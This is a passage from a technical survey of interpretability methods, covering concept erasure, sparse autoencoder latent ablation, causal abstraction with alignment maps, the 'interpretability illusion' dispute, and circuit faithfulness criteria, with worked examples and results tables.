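If the probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 and "singular" 0.1, the distance is 0.4 and the completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4, or 0.2. Selectivity applies the same idea to a property that should stay the same:

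selectivity = 1 − TV(output before the edit, output after it) / largest possible distance

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit that does nothing gets no credit for its perfect selectivity.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "The boy with the keys [blank] the door". The target property was the number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the number of the noun nearest the verb, "keys". Some methods remove the subject's number, while others change it to the opposite value. The table shows results for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

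| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | Removes number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, which searches for a small subspace to delete | Removes number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Changes number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM, which follows a nonlinear probe's gradient | Changes number | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as iterative projection but moves each activation to the other side of their boundaries instead of onto them. Canby and colleagues think removal does badly because it has no natural counterpart. Changing the subject's number corresponds to writing "boys" for "boy", but no English sentence has a subject without number. The validation probes had seen only ordinary activations, so their predictions on the edited ones may be unreliable. Low completeness could therefore mean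 that the edit left information behind or that the probe works poorly on unfamiliar input. BERT's output layer also receives this unfamiliar input, so a drop in its accuracy is harder to interpret too. Canby and colleagues did not test mean projection or LEACE.

Changing a property also gives a more specific prediction than removing it. If a model uses the subject's number, changing that information should make it choose the wrong verb form, while losing the information should leave it right about half the time. AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero in most settings, which general damage would be unlikely to do. But its selectivity of 0.72 means it also disturbed information about the nearest noun, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the subject's number.

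## Removing dictionary features to test whether they matter

Erasure methods such as LEACE need labelled examples of the property they remove. Researchers can also run this kind of test with a sparse autoencoder, which already splits each activation into parts. They can remove the parts that seem to represent a property and check whether the network's output changes.

### What an ablation removes

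Let fᵢ be the activation of latent i on a token and dᵢ the direction that the latent adds. To ablate a set S of latents, the researcher subtracts their contributions from the activation h and runs the remaining layers on the result:

h′ = h − Σ_(i in S) fᵢ dᵢ

As with a single latent, the edit leaves the SAE's reconstruction error e in place, because e can be much larger than the ablation. For example, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used an SAE that missed about 21% of the activation's squared length, so e was almost half as long as the activation. One of the paper's most effective ablations removed only 5.7% of the activation's length. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) also uses another method, which compares two reconstructions, one with the latent and one without it, so that the error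 is missing from both.

Ablation does not guarantee that a concept is gone. Suppose a linear probe with weights w reads the concept. Apart from a constant, its score is

w · h = Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ) + w · e

where the sum covers every latent in the dictionary. If the latent labelled with the concept contributes 6 to a score of 10, ablating it leaves 4, which comes from other latents and from the error. LEACE would make the classes linearly indistinguishable on the data used to fit it. Ablation removes only what the researcher has labelled, though it has the advantage of leaving a token unchanged if the chosen latents are inactive there.

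### Absorption and splitting

Feature absorption, as in the earlier example of pigs and mammals, is one reason a concept can survive the ablation of its latent. *A is for Absorption* gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, which was prompted to name the first letter of a word. One latent was active on most words that start with S but not on "short". Another latent, active on variants of "short", supplied the letter there. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active.

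On "short", ablating this second latent reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than ablating any other latent. After the letter direction was removed from the latent, ablating what was left had no significant effect, so the model had relied on the part that encoded the letter.

Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate latents represent them with a total activation of 2. One latent that points halfway between them reconstructs the model's activation equally well with an activation of only √2, or about 1.41, so this arrangement reduces the sparsity penalty. In a test with four artificial features, an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE merged them in this way. The researchers found absorption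 in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

Ablating the "starts with S" latent does nothing on the word "short", because the latent is already inactive. Ablating the "short" latent removes the information about the first letter, but probably also other information about the word. A researcher who can only ablate whole latents therefore probably can't remove the first-letter information alone.

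Splitting is a simpler problem, in which several latents with clear meanings each cover part of a concept. One SAE had separate latents for words that start with a lowercase L and an uppercase L, so ablating only one leaves the other half of the concept in place. Researchers can find such latents by adding them to a probe one at a time and keeping those that clearly improve it. This works less well for absorption, where the missing cases may be spread over many latents that each respond to a single word.

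### Latents behind a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the latents most closely aligned with a probe are the ones that affect the model's answers. Their probe separates true from false statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. They instructed the chat version of Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly, and it replied "True" or "False" to each statement.

They ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents in two ways. The first ranking uses the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how well a latent's direction aligns with the probe. The second uses the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to the latent's activation. Only two latents were in the top 16 of both rankings, so they built the shared set from longer lists, keeping 16 latents that appeared in both. The table shows how many answers changed after each ablation, and how far the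 ablation moved the probe's score relative to its original size.

| What they removed | Answers changed | Shift in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18% | – |
| 16 latents that contribute most to the probe's score | 18% | 0.40 |
| 16 latents high in both rankings | 12% | 0.05 |
| 16 latents best aligned with the probe | 6–7% | 0.16 |
| 16 latents with the largest gradients | 5% | 0.06 |
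| 16 random latents | 1% | 0.00 |

The model always replied "True" or "False", so the ablations did not simply break its ability to answer. The size of the edit does not explain the differences either. The latents best aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's length, more than twice as much as the shared set, but removing them changed fewer answers.

Alignment does not measure how active a latent is. Tiwari and colleagues chose the set in the second row by training a mask to reproduce the probe's score from a few latents, using the latents' activations as well as their directions. Removing this set changed almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. They conclude that a probe can help find latents the model uses, but that its weights alone do not identify them well.

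The advantage of the shared set over the aligned one is less certain. Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared latents partly by their influence on the same output they later measured. When they chose latents on half the statements and tested them on the other half, 28 shared latents changed 12.2% of the answers, while 28 latents from the probe's ranking alone changed 8.5%.

They also point out that 86 of 90 changed answers in one run went from "True" to "False", which they take as a sign of specific control. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so about 80 of 90 random changes would have gone in that direction. The model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the ablation did not make it more truthful.

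### The same network through different dictionaries

Hoang and colleagues found much larger effects in Gemma-2-2B. They used four tasks in which the prompt shows the model what to do:

- In copying, the model finds an earlier occurrence of a sequence of random words and repeats the word that followed it.
- In labelling, the prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words, and the model finds the trigger words in a new list and gives their label.
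- In rule completion, the model applies a rule about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin".
- In translation, the model translates a word after seeing several examples.

The experiment used only prompts that the model answered correctly, so accuracy before ablation was 100%. For each task and SAE, it ablated together a set of latents that were active at the end of at least 90% of the prompts, leaving the reconstruction error in place. The controls were ablations of 20 other sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their latents were active. The table gives accuracy in percent after ablation, with the control average in parentheses.

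| Task | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7 (98.3) | 65.1 (95.7) | 64.3 (95.8) |
| Labelling | 76.5 (93.4) | 18.4 (93.6) | 19.9 (94.7) |
| Rule completion | 71.3 (94.4) | 47.1 (95.7) | 17.9 (92.1) |
| Translation | 89.9 (98.7) | 72.9 (98.2) | 66.0 (97.5) |

The chosen latents did more damage than the controls in all twelve cases. In the labelling task, ablating nine TopK latents reduced accuracy to 18.4%, while ablating 25 latents of the ReLU SAE reduced it only to 76.5%. The network, layer and prompts were the same, so the difference must come from the dictionaries and the latents selected from them. A small effect can therefore result from the SAE rather than the network.

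The results do not show what the nine latents do. A latent that the model needs to give any one-word answer would be active on nearly every prompt and would pass the selection. The sets of latents for different tasks also overlapped. Accuracy doesn't distinguish a wrong label from an unrelated reply, but Tiwari and colleagues' check on the replies would help to do so.

Hoang and colleagues also removed single latents and measured how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. A latent's effect rarely had the same direction from prompt to prompt. For latents selected on the prompt-defined tasks, the effect was mostly diffuse. So a latent can matter for a task without having a single effect that a short description could capture.

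### Fifteen latents with little effect

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found much smaller effects in GPT-2 on the indirect object task with John and Mary. The SAE had 1,024 latents and was trained on 2,000 prompts of this kind. For each of 16 names, at least one latent was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less active when that name was the one to avoid.

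Ablating one of these latents reduced the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 logits (the units of a model's scores for possible next tokens), but only on prompts where the latent's own name was the answer. When Munigety ablated 15 such latents together, the average preference fell from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, and the model still answered 98.4% of the prompts correctly. Munigety concludes that the latents contribute to the answer but are not necessary, and that the network has redundant pathways.

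Each of the 15 ablated latents concerns a single name, and each prompt has only one right answer, so the ablation may remove only one or two latents that support the answer on a typical prompt. Almost 90 latents are active on an average prompt, and the 15 together account for only 31% of the variance in the activations. Information about the name could easily have remained in the other latents, even if later layers have no redundancy.

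How active a latent was also did not predict its effect well. When Munigety reworded the prompts to "it was John who handed a drink to", the latents stayed strongly active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. Among ten latents, those that distinguished most sharply between the right and wrong roles tended to have smaller effects, though the correlation of −0.56 is not significant for so few latents.

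### Whether an ablation carries over to another SAE

If an ablation reveals something about the network, a second SAE trained on the same layer should contain a latent whose removal does the same thing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed and paired their latents by the similarity of their directions. Li then ablated a latent, separately ablated its partner, and compared the resulting changes δ and δ′ in the model's output:

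output error = Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖²

Both sums run over the test images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change. Of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, 12%, 41% and 70% passed.

Similar directions did not guarantee that a pair would pass. In the setting with the lowest share, 208 of the 512 pairs with similar directions in both the encoder and the decoder failed. Splitting does not seem to explain most failures. When Li replaced the partner with up to eight latents chosen to imitate the original, the number of passing pairs rose only from 1,790 to 1,795 in the best setting.

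As a control, Li paired latents with those of SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, and none of 3,200 pairs passed in any setting. This was almost certain in advance, because the error at the edited layer can be 0.25 or less only if the two directions have a cosine of at least 0.87. The closest of 6,144 random directions in these models' 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. The control confirms that pairs do not pass by accident, but the 12 to 70% range is more informative, because in the worst setting the effects of most ablations depended on which SAE the researcher trained.

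### Ablation in SAEBench

SAEBench includes two tasks based on ablation. In spurious correlation removal, which failed Chanin's audit, the data include short biographies. Karvonen and colleagues train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it also learns to rely on gender. They ablate the latents most closely associated with gender and test the classifier on a balanced set:

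score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

The best possible accuracy is that of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the best possible is 90%, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation extends the idea to several classes, such as five professions. It trains a probe for each class and ablates the latents for one class at a time:

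score = average drop in accuracy for the targeted class − average drop for the other classes

A high score means that each class has its own latents.

Both tasks measure how an ablation affects a probe the researcher trained, without running the rest of the network. They therefore test how well a dictionary separates concepts, not whether the network uses those concepts. They also reuse the original probe instead of training a new one, which might still detect gender in the edited activations.

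Chanin recommends against using either task. When 500 latents were ablated, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would make an untrained SAE look better. With ten latents, the score for targeted probe perturbation barely correlated with how well SAEs recovered planted directions. Karvonen and colleagues themselves found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised Pythia model scored higher on targeted probe perturbation than SAEs trained on the trained model. They warn that the two are hard to compare because the probes on the random model were less accurate to begin with.

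Another SAEBench task does measure the network's output. The intervention sets latents that are active on text about dangerous biology to negative values, which goes further than ablation. With a good SAE, this lowers the model's accuracy on questions about that subject without hurting its accuracy on other subjects.

### Replacing a value in RAVEL

RAVEL, the causal-editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, replaces latent values instead of removing them. To move Paris to Japan, the researcher combines the latent values for "Paris" and "Tokyo":

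z′ = m ⊙ z_Tokyo + (1 − m) ⊙ z_Paris

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and the mask m is a list of zeros and ones that selects which latents to copy. Karvonen and colleagues train the mask on 7,000 examples and test it on 3,000 others.

General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the predicted answer, "Japan", and the same was true when AlterRep changed the subject's number in BERT. RAVEL is also precise. Chanin found that a single run of each of two SAEs can reliably separate them if their scores differ by at least 0.004. A standard SAE scored 0.71, while Karvonen and colleagues reached 0.87 with a supervised method that learns its own directions.

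RAVEL allows a concept to have many latents. When Hoang and colleagues applied it to countries, the mask selected 2,828 latents from the TopK SAE and 12,900 of the ReLU SAE's 65,536. A good score is therefore weak evidence that any single latent stands for a country.

SAEBench also omits the reconstruction error in this task, because keeping it often lowered the score by about 0.02. One likely reason is that the error for "Paris" still contains some information about France. If so, omitting the error hides information about France that the dictionary missed.

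### Amnesic controls for latents

In their amnesic probing experiments, Elazar and colleagues compared each removal with a random one of the same size, trained new probes after the removal, and restored the true label. Researchers could apply all three checks to latents.

As a control, Tiwari and colleagues ablated 16 random latents, but they matched only the number of latents removed. If about 100 of 16,384 latents are active on a token, a random set of 16 includes an active one only about a tenth of the time, so this control rarely changes the activation. Hoang and colleagues' control is stronger because they matched how active the latents were. Munigety instead compared prompts containing a latent's own name with prompts containing other names. This shows that the effect is specific, but not that it is larger than the effect of removing other active latents. Li's random decoders and shuffled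 pairs test the matching between SAEs, not the importance of a latent.

Another option is to match the length of the change. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this for whole blocks of a vision model, using edits with the same length and position as the ablation but no relation to what the block computed. For latents, a researcher could subtract a random vector of the same length as Σ fᵢ dᵢ on each token.

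None of the main ablation experiments in the four studies included training a new probe for the removed concept. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated the shared latents, the original probe's score changed by only 5% of its size. Truth was therefore almost certainly still decodable, so the 12% of answers that changed don't show how the model would behave without that information.

New probes are also needed on later layers, because those layers can rebuild what an edit removes, as they did in BERT. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent. After the next attention step, a new linear probe explained 90.9% of the variance in that measure, compared with 91.2% without the erasure.

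None of the four main experiments includes a control that restores the concept's true value after ablation. Switching the ablated latents back on would not isolate the concept, because it would restore everything they carried. The control would need to add back only the concept, for example as a fixed step along the difference between the class means. If the original answers returned, the loss of the concept would explain the effect; if not, the latents probably carried something else that mattered. The experiment on "short" came close by separating the letter from the rest of the latent.

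### Compensation by other components

An ablation can also have little effect because other parts of the network compensate for it. Researchers call this self-repair and have seen it repeatedly in language models. In GPT-2, for example, backup attention heads take over part of the name task when the main heads are removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is present before any ablation. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these neurons by a factor λ, which is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it matches the opposite kind of statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right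 answer:

contribution = c + γ λ

The constant c is what the unit contributes without the signal, and γ measures how it responds to the signal. γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units and negative for 52 of those 68. A unit with a negative γ counteracts the main neurons in the normal model and stops doing so when their signal disappears.

Suppose the main neuron contributes 5 to the right answer, and a later unit has c = 0.5 and γ = −2. In the normal model the later unit contributes −1.5, so the total is 3.5. When the signal is removed, the neuron contributes 0 and the later unit contributes 0.5. The ablation therefore lowers the total by 3, which is the network's actual loss but understates the neuron's direct contribution of 5.

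If a backup switched on only after damage, the relationship would bend rather than follow a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines using three values of λ and predicted the results at two others, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. They chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share that compensates may differ elsewhere, including among SAE latents.

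A researcher can look for compensation by removing the main components and then searching for others that have become more important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this method to find backups in circuits. The method can reveal overdetermined behaviour, which ablating components one at a time would miss.

Ablating a latent in too late a layer can also hide its importance. Karvonen and colleagues note that ablating latents on the word to be spelled has no effect in later layers, because the model has already moved the letter information to the position where it will answer. Latents can also cancel one another's effects. Tiwari and colleagues changed up to 31% of answers by ablating 96 shared latents, but only 10% by ablating 126, because the additional latents pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

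New probes would help to interpret Munigety's result. If a probe can still decode the right name from the edited activation, the 15 latents did not contain all the information about it. If the probe fails there but one succeeds a few layers later, the network probably recovered the name from elsewhere. Failure at every layer would be better evidence that the model does not need the name's representation, but not conclusive. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studies image classifiers, notes that a cue can be almost undecodable by a linear probe and still affect the decision, for instance because later computation has already incorporated it.

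## Searching for causal variables inside a network

Researchers have extended the kind of replacement that RAVEL uses from single facts to whole algorithms. They propose steps a network might use to solve a task, look for the result of each step in its activations, and check whether changing that result alters the output as the algorithm predicts. This can provide evidence that the network uses the information, which probing alone could not do. The evidence is not conclusive, because researchers also have to fit a map from the activations to the algorithm's steps, and a flexible map can learn the task itself, as a flexible probe can.

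### Swapping a variable between two inputs

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network. A common test case is hierarchical equality. The input is four items, and the answer is "yes" if the first two items match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One possible algorithm has two intermediate variables:

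left = (x₁ = x₂), right = (x₃ = x₄), answer = (left = right)

For the input A, A, B, C, left is true and right is false, so the answer is "no". For the input D, E, F, F, left is false. If a researcher takes the value of left from the second input and puts it into the first, left and right are both false, and the algorithm now answers "yes". The researcher carries out the same swap in the network:

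1. Run both inputs and store their activations at one layer.
2. Apply an alignment map φ, which rewrites each activation in new coordinates. Some of these coordinates are assigned to left.
3. Copy those coordinates from the second input to the first.
4. Reverse the map and run the remaining layers on the result.

The swap succeeds if the network outputs "yes". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If each pair matches half the time, swaps that change nothing would score about 50%.

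The simplest alignment map uses the neurons themselves as coordinates. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, however, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) gives this as the reason for distributed alignment search, which uses a rotation instead. The researcher trains the rotation by gradient descent so that the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's, while the network stays frozen. If the variable has a single coordinate, with direction v of length one, the swap is

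h′ = h₁ + (v · h₂ − v · h₁) v

where h₁ is the activation being edited and h₂ is the one that supplies the new value. The algorithm provides the labels for this training, so distributed alignment search is a fitted readout too. It differs from a probe in that its loss depends on what the network does after the edit.

### Why an unrestricted map always exists

Causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm that solves a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

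- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the freedom to choose which activation a swap produces. Each input has its own activation, so the input can be determined from it, and φ can put the value of left in one coordinate and the rest of the information in the others. A swap then combines left from one input with the rest of another, and often no ordinary input produces that combination. The reverse map must turn the combination into some activation, and it can be defined to give one for which the network outputs the algorithm's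 answer. There are always enough of these, since small changes to an activation usually leave the answer the same.

Such a map computes the algorithm's answer itself and uses the network only to output it. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that the map exists, but not that training would find it or that it would work on new inputs.

### Alignment with untrained networks

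Sutter and colleagues tested what maps can learn in practice by comparing individual neurons, rotations and a nonlinear map built from a reversible neural network. They first used small networks with three layers of 16 units, trained on hierarchical equality to over 99% accuracy. With a rotation, interchange-intervention accuracy was high in the early layers and fell substantially in the third. With the nonlinear map, it was close to perfect in every layer. From the rotation results alone, a researcher might conclude that the network stores the two equalities early and then combines them.

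On networks with random weights, the most flexible map exceeded 80% in the best of five runs, well above 50%. The theorem does not cover these networks because they do not solve the task. Not every algorithm fit in practice. One that stores the first item and then computes the answer directly stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map.

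They then turned to indirect object identification, where the model must name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is named first or second, then outputs the other name. For "Mary and John met at the bar, and John gave a mango to", a swap that changes this variable from "second" to "first" should change the answer from "Mary" to "John".

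Among Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet the nonlinear map reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. Untrained models cannot identify the recipient, so the map itself must have learned to produce the right answers.

Much of this success depended on the test sentences reusing names from the training data, even though the sentences themselves were new. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the rotation did reasonably well. Separating the names exposed the false alignment, just as testing a probe on unseen words reveals whether it has memorised each word's tag.

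### Linearity as an assumption

Sutter and colleagues compare their results with the debate over how powerful a probe should be, which produced control tasks and description length but no agreed limit. They note that other researchers had already applied control tasks to causal abstraction in 2024. Such controls are still needed when intervening on the network, because the map can learn which edits produce the desired outputs.

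Restricting φ to rotations avoids the theorem, but it also assumes that the network stores variables along straight directions, which is not always true. Some language models, for example, represent the days of the week on a circle. A rotation might miss such a variable or capture only part of it, but a map flexible enough to find any variable could also align the network with an algorithm it does not use. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity.

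The complexity a map needs is still informative. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn indirect object identification after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later in training, and the rotation came close only on the fully trained model. Training had evidently arranged the information so that a simpler map could use it. Similarly, probing researchers found that training the model made a much larger difference to a probe's accuracy when the probe had fewer labels to learn from.

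Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to compute (a and b) or (b and c), where each letter stands for whether two items match. One algorithm computes the two "and" terms first, while another computes "a or c" and then combines it with b. Both always give the same answer, but swapping their intermediate variables has different effects. They trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another network to store the second algorithm's variables there.

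At that layer, a rotation aligned each network almost perfectly with its own algorithm, while the wrong algorithm scored about 75% on the first network and 65% on the second. With the nonlinear map, the wrong algorithm scored almost as well as the right one on the first network, and both algorithms scored perfectly on the second. Restricting the map to be linear therefore helped identify the algorithm, but the training had also placed the variables on particular neurons, which made them easy to find with a rotation.

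### A direction that activates a dormant pathway

Even a linear swap can produce the predicted output in a way that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units and computes

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The first unit contains x but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always zero. Only the third carries x to the output.

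Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants the network to behave as if it were 5. The activations for these inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the first unit gives (5, 0, 1), and the output is still 1. Swapping the second unit changes nothing, because it is zero for both inputs. But the researcher can also swap along the direction halfway between them, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two activations differ by 4/√2 along v, so the swap adds

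(4/√2) · v = (2, 2, 0)

The edited activation is (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The swap succeeds completely even though the third unit has not changed. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the swap transferred half of it to the dormant unit.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a real model, GPT-2 Small, on indirect object identification. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name is repeated, and that later heads use the signal to pick the other name. Layer 8's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the signal in the MLP and another in the residual stream, the running sum through which layers pass information.

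The MLP's 3,072 hidden values pass through a matrix that has only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions cannot affect the rest of the network. Researchers can therefore remove the disconnected part of the learned direction and repeat the swap. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the gap between the right name's logit and the wrong name's. At 100% the average gap is zero, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the model switched to the wrong name.

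| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's hidden values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

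The direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than swapping the whole MLP, and most of that effect came from the disconnected part, which later layers cannot read. The disconnected and connected parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal split in the small example. No direction in the residual stream is completely disconnected, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part of the residual-stream direction that three important attention heads cannot read. That direction kept most of its effect.

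The test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence templates, so memorised names cannot explain these results. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the direction's existence is little evidence of what this MLP has learned. They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead and checking the result with other methods.

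### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call this effect an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers partly ignore, so a direction that faithfully represents a variable will usually have a disconnected part too.

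They apply the removal test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries x. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. When they use only the second part, the swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of 1.8, so the test seems to reject a good direction.

This depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one restores the output to 5. Wu and colleagues state that Makelov and colleagues' code does this rescaling, but they are wrong that it would make the drop even larger. After rescaling, the misleading direction also gives 5, because this network's output depends on only one direction and both swaps reduce to it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and does better than the good one. So the removal test cannot tell the good direction from the misleading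 one in this example, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial in the small network, since rotating the hidden units swaps the two directions' roles. In GPT-2, their argument depends on treating the MLP and the residual stream as separate components.

Wu and colleagues also object to how Makelov and colleagues measured success. In their example, a model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, which cuts its preference by about half without changing its answer. They consider 4.2% of answers switched a failure to find anything, and report around 85% interchange-intervention accuracy in their own work on another model. But the effect in GPT-2 was larger than their example suggests. The model initially favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in the log odds would lower that to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov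 and colleagues argue that an effect of this size matters for a single component, because several components often share a signal and three such effects together would change the answer.

Another experiment by Makelov and colleagues is more open to criticism. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction could implement the trivial algorithm "return the other input's answer". They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

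The two groups agree on where GPT-2 represents the signal but disagree about what the MLP direction means. Wu and colleagues' repeated search found about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4% in that layer's MLP. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, which a swap along one direction would separate. They think this is unlikely because the effect also occurs with random MLP weights. Their results show that a successful swap does not prove that the network normally uses the direction. Wu and colleagues show that the network may still use a direction that has a disconnected part, and that researchers should check how often the answer changes. That check would have raised doubts about the MLP direction, but it would not have caught the nonlinear maps that scored 100% on random networks.

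### Restricting the map

*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that maps only slightly more flexible than rotations can produce false alignments. These maps rotate the activation and then apply an invertible linear transformation to a few of the new coordinates. In some cases, transforming two coordinates was enough.

The small network suggests why this matters. A rotation has to read and write a variable along the same direction, so it can transfer at most half of a difference from the disconnected unit to the dormant one. A general linear map can read along a direction u and write along a different direction w:

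h′ = h₁ + (u · h₂ − u · h₁) w, where u · w = 1

With u = (1, 2, 0) and w = (0, 0.5, 0), the swap from 1 to 5 adds 2 to the dormant unit and leaves the others unchanged, so the output is again 5. Making w longer and adjusting u lets the map amplify the difference by any amount. A map's linearity therefore does not determine how restricted it is.

Researchers can check alignment maps as they check probes, by fitting the same kind of map to a random network, testing it on new names, and reporting accuracy for maps of several complexities. Sutter and colleagues did all three. The first two checks are most informative together, because the false alignment with the random network disappeared only when the map was tested on new names.

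In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two models use the same algorithm, without specifying what it is, so they don't need to fit a map to a proposed algorithm. For each model, they create variants by altering components that do not contribute to the task. They measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If the two models use the same algorithm, a model should resemble the other model's variants about as closely as it resembles its own.

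They tested this on networks built to detect whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10, using six known algorithms. Networks with the same algorithm had high agreement scores. Networks with different sorting-based algorithms had an average score of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with networks that used counting. On indirect object identification, average agreement was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier reports that the families use different circuits. However, the method requires knowing which components can safely be altered, and it still depends on the assumption that linear transformations are the right way to compare activations.

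## Testing whether a circuit explains a behaviour

In an alignment search, researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. In most circuit research, they instead find the components that matter for a behaviour, then work out what each one does. They don't fit an alignment map, but they still choose one subset of components from an enormous number of possible subsets, usually by a score.

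### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed three criteria for evaluating circuits that later studies build on. The paper examined GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the name task with John and Mary. Its circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads signal which name is repeated, and name-mover heads then copy the other name to the output.

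"Interpretability in the Wild" ran its circuit alone by replacing the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over prompts that have the same template but three unrelated names. The average keeps information about grammar but loses information about which name is repeated. The paper never ablated the MLPs, so all of them stayed active whenever the circuit was tested.

Let F be the average difference between the right name's logit and the wrong name's, M the full model, C the circuit, and M \ K the model with the components K ablated. The criteria are:

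- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
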